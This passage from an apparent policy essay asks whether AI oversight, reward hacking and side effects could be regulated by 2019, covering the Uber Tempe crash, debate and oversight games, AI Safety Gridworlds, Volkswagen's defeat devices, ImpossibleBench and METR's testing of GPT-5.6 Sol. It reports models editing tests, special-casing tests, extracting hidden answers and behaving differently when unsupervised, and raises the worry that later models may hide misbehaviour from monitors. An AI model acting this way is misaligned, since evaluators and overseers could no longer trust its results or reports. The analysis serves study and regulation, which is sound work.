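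The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash. Over the whole trip, the operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

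On paper, Uber's supervisor was qualified. She had completed a three-week training programme, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance. Uber's policy prohibited phones and required operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The company could have discovered the problem, because a camera in the car faced the operator. But managers seldom watched the recordings, usually only after somebody had reported an infraction, and Uber could not document how often they did. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed hers. Through the reviews it did carry out in the ten months or so before the crash, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

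Uber had also removed a safeguard: until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the front passenger seat and took notes on the system's behaviour. Uber gave this task to the driver after installing a simpler tablet, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. Studies of air traffic control, aviation accidents and industrial monitoring had found the same tendency, and people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Improving the automation can therefore make its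 supervisor less reliable. Streaming a show was still a deliberate choice, and the NTSB did not excuse it.

Arizona's 2015 order on automated vehicles required only that someone direct the car if necessary. The NTSB recommended that the state require a plan for managing operator inattention and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. It also recommended that NHTSA require firms that test automated cars to submit safety reports, and that NHTSA check whether these firms monitor their operators adequately.

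By then, Uber had shown that such monitoring was practical. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The 15-second limit for lane-keeping systems would have been too long in Tempe, where the whole sequence took less than six seconds.

### How many decisions to check

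Where a person cannot watch everything, a firm can check a random sample, which works well for common failures. If a manager had looked at ten random moments from the Tempe operator's trip, the manager would have had about a 98% chance of finding her looking down at least once. One such moment would have proved little, but three or four out of ten would have been a good reason to watch the rest.

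Rare failures are much harder to find. Suppose an automated system gets 1 decision in 1,000 badly wrong, and a reviewer checks 1,000 decisions at random. The chance that the sample contains no bad decision is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A firm could easily conclude from such a sample that the system was faultless, even if it made a million decisions a year and got about 1,000 of them badly wrong.

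That assumes the reviewer recognises every bad decision. If $p$ is the proportion of bad decisions and $s$ is the share of them that the reviewer recognises, the chance of finding none in $n$ checks is

$$(1 - ps)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 in 1,000, this gives the following results:

| Bad decisions the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding none in 1,000 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
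|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | About 3,000 |
| Half | 61% | About 6,000 |
| One in ten | 90% | About 30,000 |

A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses half of the bad decisions, together they miss a quarter, and the chance of finding none in 1,000 checks falls from 61% to 47%. If both miss the same ones, the chance stays at 61%. The same is true of AI reviewers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of different language models become more similar as the models become more capable.

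The sample cannot reveal $s$, because a reviewer who finds nothing may be looking at good decisions or may be careless. For the same reason, the number of decisions that a bank's reviewers overturn is weak evidence of whether they are rubber-stamping. To measure $s$, a firm has to plant known errors. Airports did this long before 2019 by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. If a firm plants 100 errors and the reviewer catches 50, the true detection rate is probably between 40% and 60%.

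But planted errors can make a reviewer seem more reliable than usual. In a laboratory search task modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. So an inspector would have to plant errors rarely, which makes the measurement slow. Somebody also has to know what the errors look like to plant them.

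### Supervising a system that knows more

That last condition fails when the system is better at the task than its supervisor. To address this, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. They tested the idea using a small program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. It was right 88.9% of the time when two systems that could see the whole picture chose the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

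The experiment did measure oversight, and anyone could have repeated it. But the measurement was possible only because the researchers knew which digit each picture showed, and nobody had shown that success with digits predicted success with anything a regulator cared about.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a more ambitious attempt by Joshua Engels and colleagues, treats oversight as a game between a supervisor and a stronger system that tries to get past it. The paper rates both players with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below its opponent is expected to win about 1 game in 11. The researchers measured how a language model's skill at four oversight games depends on its general ability. In one game, the stronger model hides a flaw in a computer program and the weaker one has to find it.

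They also considered a chain of supervision, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. For a general gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 10% in the hidden-flaw game, and 13.5% and 9.4% in the other two. The rates were lower for larger gaps. Because the result depends so heavily on the game, a regulator could not take a pass mark from one game and apply it to a medical or financial system. The games also have a known winner, which real decisions often lack.

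### What a regulator could have required in 2019

Before 2020, regulators could already require human supervision of lane-keeping systems in cars, if supervision meant only that drivers kept their hands on the wheel. UN Regulation No. 79 already contained the metric, the threshold and the test, and the manufacturer was responsible for the result.

Regulators had part of what they needed to require human supervisors to pay attention. Cameras could measure how long a driver looked away, and NHTSA's 2013 guidelines on in-car devices recommended tasks that a driver can complete with glances of no more than two seconds, which was a starting point for a limit. Nobody had established how long a person supervising an automated car could safely look away. Even so, a regulator could have required test operators to use such cameras, set their own limit and keep the recordings. For decisions about people,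 it could have required a named reviewer with the power to change the outcome, a maximum workload and a record of every change.

Methods for checking that human supervision works were partly ready before 2020 in fields where experts agree on what counts as a mistake. For example, a regulator could have required a bank to plant faulty loan decisions among the real ones and report how many its reviewers caught. There was not yet evidence to support a general pass mark, so the bank would have had to propose and defend its own.

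Proof that supervision worked was not yet available for scalable oversight as the 2016 paper defines it. A regulator could have ordered developers to compare their proxies with a full evaluation a set number of times, and an inspector could have counted those evaluations. But the inspector could not have told from the finished cleaning robot whether there had been enough evaluations, because that would have meant spending hours checking each of a very large number of offices it had cleaned.

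## Testing for reward hacking

To detect reward hacking, a tester needs a second measure that is closer to what the designer wanted than the stated objective. For example, a cleaning robot scored on how few messes it sees can earn a perfect score by covering its camera. An inspector who has no time to examine every office and relies on that score would count the hack as a success.

The second measure can be imperfect, and it can be too slow or expensive for training as long as someone can afford to use it a few times before sale. For example, an inspector could wipe the floors of twenty offices with a white cloth and compare the dirt with the robot's own score. A robot that is bad at cleaning does badly on both measures, but one that gives itself 98% and leaves the floors dirty has probably found a hack. The manufacturer must not train on the second measure, because the robot may then learn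 to clean only the spots that inspectors wipe.

### What each cause requires of a test

Amodei and colleagues list six causes of reward hacking, and a test that deals with one can miss another.

A partly observed goal is the simplest cause of reward hacking to test for. The robot can measure the state of the office only through its own sensors, so the designer bases the reward on their readings. The tester has to measure the office with instruments the robot does not control.

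Under Goodhart's law, a good measure stops being good once people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot might then pour the bleach down the drain. The correlation was real when the designer checked it and broke down only under strong optimisation, so evidence from before training is of little use. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising. A tester who stopped halfway through training would have found nothing wrong. Testers therefore have to test the finished system and repeat the test after every retraining.

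Feedback loops take time to appear. If a system shows popular advertisements in larger type, they attract more clicks, which makes them look even more popular. The tester would have to follow the system for weeks, or show some users the advertisements in random sizes to see which ones they click on when size doesn't depend on popularity.

A system can also tamper with the sensor or chip that calculates its reward. For example, a program that plays a board game could interfere with the sensor that counts the score. Amodei and colleagues are particularly concerned about cases where a person gives the reward, since the system then has a reason to coerce that person. A tester would need to keep a record of the results in a place the system cannot access. The tester would also have to think of an opportunity for tampering and give it to the system.

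The other two causes are complexity and abstraction. Complicated programs have more bugs for a system to exploit. If a neural network scores how tidy a room is, the system may find a strange arrangement of objects that gets a high score. In both cases the tester has to search for weaknesses, and failing to find any is only weak evidence that there are none.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggests a test that does not need a full account of what the designer wanted. The developer builds in a plausible weakness, called a trip wire, and stops the system if it exploits the weakness. The result is a clear yes or no, although a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire and do something less obvious instead. The paper also suggests combining several rewards, which should be harder to hack than one. But some bad behaviour affects all of them together. For instance, covering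 a camera would defeat both a dirt detector and a clutter detector that rely on it.

### A hidden score in small worlds

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of simulated worlds, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. Every world has a reward function, which the system learns from, and a performance function, which is hidden from it. The performance function measures what the researchers actually want, including safe behaviour.

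Two of the worlds deal with reward hacking. In the boat race, the system should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points each time it enters a marked tile in the right direction. It can earn as many points as it would by racing if it repeatedly steps off one tile and back on, which gives 3 points every second move. The performance function counts net progress around the track, so a boat that goes back and forth scores nothing.

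In the tomato garden, the system waters plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered to the system. When the system steps into the cell that contains a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. The performance function counts only the plants that are actually watered.

Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. They used 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. Both algorithms earned high rewards in both worlds but did poorly on the hidden measure. The boats went back and forth, and the gardeners stayed in the bucket. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither algorithm was designed to cope with a faulty reward.

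One objection is that the test is unfair, because a system that knows only its reward cannot tell whether the bucket waters the tomatoes or only makes them look watered. Leike and colleagues reply that they chose such cases deliberately, because designers want a system to follow the spirit of an objective and not just the letter. The objection matters less to a regulator, who holds the manufacturer responsible rather than the algorithm. A customer whose tomatoes die has a fair complaint even if the system's mistake was reasonable.

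*AI Safety Gridworlds* gave testers a numerical score, and any laboratory could repeat the experiment. But the method works only because the researchers wrote the true objective themselves. In real applications, they point out, that objective is only implicit in the designer's wishes, and neither the designer nor the system has access to it. Each performance function also fits only its own environment, so the one for the tomato-watering task cannot be used to score the boat race. Leike and colleagues add that a set of tests can show that a problem is present but cannot prove its absence.

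### Collections of cases

The better-known evidence before 2020 consisted of anecdotes. Researchers had collected many cases of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, including a list by Victoria Krakovna and others that Skalse and colleagues call extensive. One experiment was supposed to evolve a circuit that produced its own regular signal, but the circuit became a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. In the boat-racing video game that inspired the boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the boat circled endlessly to collect bonuses. Skalse and colleagues also cite a human example, in which universities rejected their best applicants to appear more selective.

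In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) give a hypothetical example closer to a consumer product. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. They observe that a program with no explicit bugs can succeed by its own metrics without doing what its designer wanted.

An inspector can use such collections to learn what to look for, much like SOTIF's lists of triggering events, but not to estimate how often reward hacking occurs. Fifty cases could come from a hundred trained systems or from a million, and researchers are more likely to report the amusing ones. According to Skalse and colleagues, a 2022 study by Pan and others found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. That study used deliberately imperfect rewards, so its result suggests how often a faulty reward leads to hacking, but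 not how many products have a faulty reward.

### Volkswagen and the ban on defeat devices

The closest rule to a ban on reward hacking was in vehicle emissions law. Before 2015, the United States and the European Union had banned defeat devices, which are elements of a vehicle's design that make its emission controls less effective in conditions expected in normal use. The law allows exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage.

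Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test from information such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges in the United States and pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

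Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit, depending on the car and the route. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

The laboratory test failed because the car could detect it, not because it measured the wrong gas or used the wrong unit. Regulators could therefore write a rule that required measuring the same quantity somewhere else. Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have also had to pass a test on the road. At first the rule allowed them up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because portable instruments are less precise. By 2019, regulators had a metric, a threshold and a test for this form of gaming, and a manufacturer to hold responsible.

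Some of this also applies to systems that learn. Leike and colleagues cite the diesel scandal as a real case of what they call the absent supervisor. In their simulated version, a supervisor is present in half the runs, and only in those runs does the system lose 30 points for taking a shortcut to the goal. Both algorithms they tested learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away, although nobody had programmed them to. An inspector could check a product for this by running it in conditions that resemble a test and in conditions that do not. A difference in behaviour would be suspicious even without a complete description of good behaviour.

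However, many hacks do not depend on whether anyone is testing. A gardening robot with a bucket over its head behaves the same way in the laboratory and in the garden, so comparing the two would not reveal the hack. Emissions regulators could also measure emissions on the road in an agreed unit, grams per kilometre or per mile, but there is no agreed unit for how tidy an office is.

The legal definition also fits learned systems badly. It refers to an element of design, which investigators can look for in the software and ask the manufacturer to justify. US manufacturers had to disclose such elements when they applied for certification. A neural network may contain no separate instruction for an investigator to find, and its developer cannot disclose a trick they have not noticed. Volkswagen's software was also deliberate, so it was not an accident under the 2016 definition. A penalty can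 stop an engineer from writing such software and give a developer a reason to look for accidental hacks, but it does not provide a method for finding them.

### Would separately collected data reveal a hack?

The separately labelled database in SOTIF's Annex G could serve as a second measure. It can expose coincidences in the training data, such as the motorcycles in sunshine, but not an error that both sets of labels share. For example, if labellers are told to mark a pedestrian only when the whole body is visible, people half hidden behind parked cars will be unmarked in both databases. A system that ignores such people scores perfectly on both and is dangerous on the road. To find such sources of bias, ISO recommends a process failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers consider how each step of the work could go wrong. This might reveal the bad instruction, but only if somebody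 on the team thinks to question it.

Annex G also concerns systems that recognise objects. A system that chooses actions influences what it sees next, so a fixed set of recordings cannot show everything it would do. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that exploits a weakness in its sensors to avoid a penalty for driving too close to others. This behaviour might not appear in any database, but an inspector could find it on a test track by measuring the distance between cars with a separate instrument.

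### A formal definition

In 2019 nobody had published a formal definition of reward hacking for a regulator to use. Skalse and colleagues provided the first in 2022. They compare two reward functions, which can be the true one and a proxy. If $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the average totals that a policy $\pi$ earns under each, the pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

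$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The two reward functions rank the two policies in opposite order, so improving a system's proxy reward could lower its true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the owner's reward form a hackable pair. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point under the proxy and cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0, but the owner prefers the second result because it is worth 2 points to them. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about whether to clean each room.

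That changes if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 on average under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The first robot scores higher under the proxy but lower under the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the system may choose from all policies, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. The same is true if the system is limited to nearly optimal policies. But if it can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

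A regulator could not sensibly require an unhackable reward, because almost every proxy would fail. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict, since it counts a proxy and the true reward as a hackable pair even if they disagree only on policies that no system would ever find. They also stress that a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking, and that developers had usually avoided it in practice. They advise using a learned reward to train a system in a safe setting and then validating the result before release, which again requires a second measure.

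*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking with a built-in threshold. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if the system that scores highest on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than the 2022 definition. The newer definition would suit a regulator better, because the public can understand a limit of "no worse than an ordinary driver". But an inspector would still have to measure the true reward of both the system and the driver.

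### Measured cheating rates

Researchers have since found a way to measure some reward hacking without a second measure of success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives language models programming tasks that can't be completed honestly. Each task has a written specification and automatic tests that the researchers changed to contradict it. For example, if the correct answer is 4, the altered test might require 5. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, not to change the tests, and to stop and report any contradiction, so a model that passes must have cheated. The altered test works much like the trip wire that Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016.

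OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in a set involving realistic software projects with many files, but on only 2.9% in a similar set of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison was true.

The results depended heavily on the set-up. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% of the time under the strictest. The wording did not significantly affect how well models solved the original tasks. On a set of larger projects, letting the model stop and ask for human help reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks.

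A regulator could use this kind of test, since it is automatic and gives a clear result. The rule would have to specify the model's instructions and its access to the tests, much as a crash standard specifies the speed and the barrier, so it would cover only those conditions. A developer could also train a model to spot contradictory tests, which would lower the measured rate of reward hacking without making the model more honest elsewhere.

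Cheating is harder to measure when the tasks are possible, because the tester has to tell a cheat from an honest solution. Zhong and colleagues had language models check the records of their experiments for cheating. The models caught 86–89% of the cheats on the short problems but only 42–65% on the larger projects.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this difficulty in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden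 source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software set-up.

The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
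| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

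OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to evade detection. This is a serious difficulty for any legal limit on cheating, because a model that passes may be honest or may just be better at hiding what it does.

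### Reviewing the reward function itself

Even without a reliable test for reward hacking, a regulator could still make firms examine the objective before training. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) propose that a financial firm treat a reward function like any other risk policy. People would review and approve the function, and the firm would keep a record of every version.

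Their most concrete example is a system that declines suspicious payments. Its objective depends on two numbers, the cost $c_{FN}$ of approving a fraudulent payment and the cost $c_{FP}$ of declining a legitimate one. The system should decline a payment when the probability of fraud is above

$$\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If the firm sets $c_{FN}$ at 1 and $c_{FP}$ at 0.1, the system declines payments with more than about a 9% chance of fraud. If losing a customer's goodwill really costs 0.5, the limit should be 33%, and the firm is turning away many customers it should accept. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that firms often make this mistake because their accounts record fraud losses but not lost goodwill. They want people outside the team responsible for the model's accuracy figures to approve both numbers, and they want the firm to check whether wrongful refusals fall disproportionately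 on protected groups.

Regulators could require sign-off on the reward function without measuring hacking. US bank regulators could have introduced such a rule before 2020, because under their 2011 guidance they already expected independent staff to examine the reasoning behind each model. An inspector could check who had signed the approved reward function and whether it matched the one in the training software.

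A review catches only the faults that reviewers can see. A committee might well have approved the boat race's scoring, which gave points for entering tiles in the right direction. The loophole became obvious only after a system had found it. Aldridge and Krawciw also offer no evidence that review reduces reward hacking. Their survey was an informal poll on LinkedIn, and their numerical examples of systems drifting from approved behaviour use synthetic data.

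### The verdict at the end of 2019

Reward hacking was generally not ready for regulation before 2020. An outsider could recognise it when a boat in a race went in circles, but only because everyone knows what a race is. For most products, an inspector would have needed to know what the designer intended and have a way to measure it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* provided both, but only for simulated worlds of at most a hundred cells. Nobody had a threshold for failing a product, because the collections of cases gave no rates and nobody had related a score in a simulated garden to harm outside the simulation. Developers could have been held responsible for the results of reward hacking, but a regulator could have required little more than an effort to prevent it, such as having the reward function reviewed.

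Before 2020, reward hacking could be only partly regulated, in products whose results a regulator could already measure independently. A regulator could limit a car's emissions on the road, or set a minimum distance from the car in front, without knowing whether a violation came from a reward hack, a defeat device or a worn part. Such rules cover only the quantities someone has thought to measure.

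Regulators can test for reward hacking in AI systems that write software better than they could in 2019. In 2026, a regulator could require developers to report how often a model cheats on a fixed set of impossible tasks, under fixed instructions, and could run the same tasks itself. It would still have no evidence for setting a limit on cheating at 1% instead of 10%, because nobody has established how much harm either rate causes in real work.

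## Measuring side effects

A cleaning robot can do its job without any reward hacking and still break a vase, because its score measures only dirt. A regulator could name broken vases as a harm and test for them, much as it tests for exhaust emissions. It could also require the robot not to change anything it doesn't need to, including things nobody thought to list. By 2019, engineers had working methods for named harms but only a few research measures for unlisted ones, and those measures gave sensible results only after someone had made several choices by hand.

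### Harms that somebody has named

Once someone has identified a side effect, engineers can treat it like any other hazard. ISO's SOTIF specification gives the example of an automatic parking system in a car with a large item sticking out of the open boot. The system may have no information about the item, so ISO suggests allowing automatic parking only when the boot is closed. An inspector can check this restriction in a minute.

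Another of ISO's examples involves a line of cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps each car at a set distance from the one in front. Each car responds slightly late to the car ahead and has to brake harder to make up for the delay. The braking can build up along the line in an "accordion effect", until one of the systems cannot brake hard enough and its driver has to intervene. This happens even though no part has failed and each system is working as its own objective requires. The danger falls on drivers further back, who are not part of the first car's objective.

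For example, suppose the front car brakes at 2 metres per second squared and each following car brakes 10% harder than the one ahead. The first follower brakes at 2.2, which is harmless, but the sixth brakes at about 3.5. A test with only two cars would reveal no danger unless the engineers knew to compare how hard each car braked.

That comparison provides a metric. If each car brakes less hard than the one ahead, the disturbance dies out, which engineers call string stability. If each car brakes harder, the disturbance grows. *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (Gunter et al., 2019) tested seven car models from 2018 and found that none was string stable. ISO notes only that drivers might be able to control the situation and that engineers "might still" analyse the build-up, so a firm could comply with SOTIF without setting a limit.

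### Assessment before, liability after

Hazard analysis takes place while a firm designs a product. Environmental law also deals with harm to others in advance, but it does so when an authority decides whether a project goes ahead. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must describe the environmental effects of any major project that would significantly affect the environment, and compare the project with alternatives, including taking no action. The US Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the agency may still approve a harmful project once it has described the harm properly.

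An impact assessment can uncover harms that the developer overlooked, because the agency must invite comments from the public and other authorities. Canada applied the idea to software in its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019 and gave federal departments a year to comply. Before using an automated system to make decisions about people, a department must assign it one of four impact levels, based partly on whether the effects are reversible and how long they last. Officials assess each system by answering a questionnaire, so the method works for a few large systems but could not guide a robot through thousands of small actions a day.

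Product liability applies after the damage is done. The European directive of 1985, still in force in 2019, required the producer of a defective product to pay for the harm it caused, even if the producer had not been negligent. The injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Liability is the only one of these methods that automatically covers unforeseen harm, because nobody had to list the harm in advance.

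### The measures proposed in 2016

Researchers wanted a measure that would let a system avoid harms that nobody had listed. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings the way they like them. Penalising change in general might therefore be enough.

The simplest penalty is the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the environment, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$. Amodei and colleagues call this very naive, because a robot with this penalty would resist every change, including natural changes and those made by people. If somebody took a cup from the cupboard and put it on a table, the robot would score better by putting it back.

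A better penalty compares the future under the robot's plan with the future under a passive policy, such as standing still. The robot would then receive no penalty for the cup on the table, because the cup would be there anyway. However, it is not always clear what counts as passive, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing against a known safe but inefficient policy instead, although this requires first finding such a policy for each task.

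Both penalties also depend on how the designer describes the environment and measures distance. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the description includes the position of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

The third candidate penalises influence, so that the robot avoids situations in which it could easily do harm. For instance, it should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it does not plan to use the water there. One existing measure of influence is empowerment, the maximum amount of information that a system's possible actions can convey to the future state of its environment. Amodei and colleagues explain why penalising empowerment would not work as it stands. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because it is either pressed or not. A robot has maximum empowerment if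 somebody writes down its every move, although the record harms nobody. The penalty could even reward a robot for destroying a vase, because that removes the option of breaking it later.

All three candidates measure change or control rather than harm. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge this when they call avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding harm to other people's interests. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to prevent it.

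### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed the comparison with a passive policy into a measure of lost options. At each step $t$, the system receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty, $\beta \cdot d(s_t; s'_t)$. Here $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state used for comparison, and $\beta$ is a weight that the designer chooses. The deviation $d$ is

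$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

In its simplest version, $R(x; y)$ is 1 if the system can get from state $x$ to state $y$ and 0 otherwise. The formula calculates the share of all possible states (the set $S$) that the system could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. Moving a chair adds no penalty because the robot can move it back, but breaking a vase adds a large one because the robot loses every state in which the vase is whole.

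Suppose a short route earns the robot 6 points and breaks a vase, while a long route earns 4 and breaks nothing. The robot spares the vase only if the penalty exceeds 2. If the designer's description records only whether the vase is whole or broken, breaking it makes half of all states unreachable. The deviation is then 0.5, so $\beta$ must be greater than 4.

The weight needed to protect the vase depends on the description. If the description also records which of nine places the vase is in, and the robot can carry the vase between them, breaking the vase removes nine states out of ten, so a weight just above 2.2 is enough. If the description leaves out the vase, the deviation is zero and no weight will protect it.

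The penalty's weight can also be too high, because many useful tasks are irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They intend the penalty to outweigh a small gain, such as saving a few steps by walking into a vase, but not the large reward for completing the task.

This balance is not always possible. Suppose the robot's job, on either route, includes burning some waste paper, and the description has four states because the paper can be present or burnt and the vase whole or broken. Burning the paper removes two of the four states, and breaking the vase as well removes a third. The long route now scores $4 - 0.5\beta$ and the short route $6 - 0.75\beta$. The long route scores higher only if $\beta$ is above 8, but then both scores are negative and the robot does better by staying still, which scores zero. If the rewards before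 the penalty were 12 and 14 instead of 4 and 6, any weight between 8 and 24 would work. An inspector therefore needs to know the reward to judge the weight.

The formula also treats all states as equally valuable, so losing the waste paper counts as much as losing the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback. That would bring back part of the work of listing what matters.

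### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small simulated worlds and found that the two simpler ones created new kinds of bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What the robot compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the robot began | It takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the robot had never acted | It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks |
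| Stepwise inaction | The world if the robot had skipped only its latest action | In a moving car, doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee costs nothing |

The least intuitive case is the vase on the belt, which would have broken if the robot had never acted. An intact vase therefore counts as a deviation, and the robot receives a penalty at every step until the vase breaks. The stepwise baseline avoids this by penalizing each action only once. To account for delayed effects, the robot also has to predict what would happen if it did nothing after each action.

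Another test came from DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the simulated worlds with a hidden performance score. A box stands between the robot and its goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer path leaves it where the robot could push it back. The hidden score deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. Neither of the two learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested took account of whether the box could be moved back. Krakovna and colleagues' system, which used relative reachability, took the longer path and scored nearly the maximum with all three baselines.

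However, the researchers chose the weight $\beta$ for each test by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping the one with the best hidden score. A manufacturer has no such score for a real home. The exact calculation is also impractical outside small worlds. A room with 30 objects, each either whole or broken, has about a billion states, and the formula needs the reachability between every pair of states.

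### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures side effects by achievable goals instead of reachable states. Spilling paint in a factory makes it harder to achieve any goal that needs a clean floor, and breaking a machine makes it harder to produce anything that machine could make. A system that preserves its ability to pursue many different goals may therefore preserve what its designer cares about, even if nobody has told it what that is.

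The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, $R_1$ to $R_n$. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the system could expect to collect under that function if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued only that goal. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The system then learns from the adjusted reward

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

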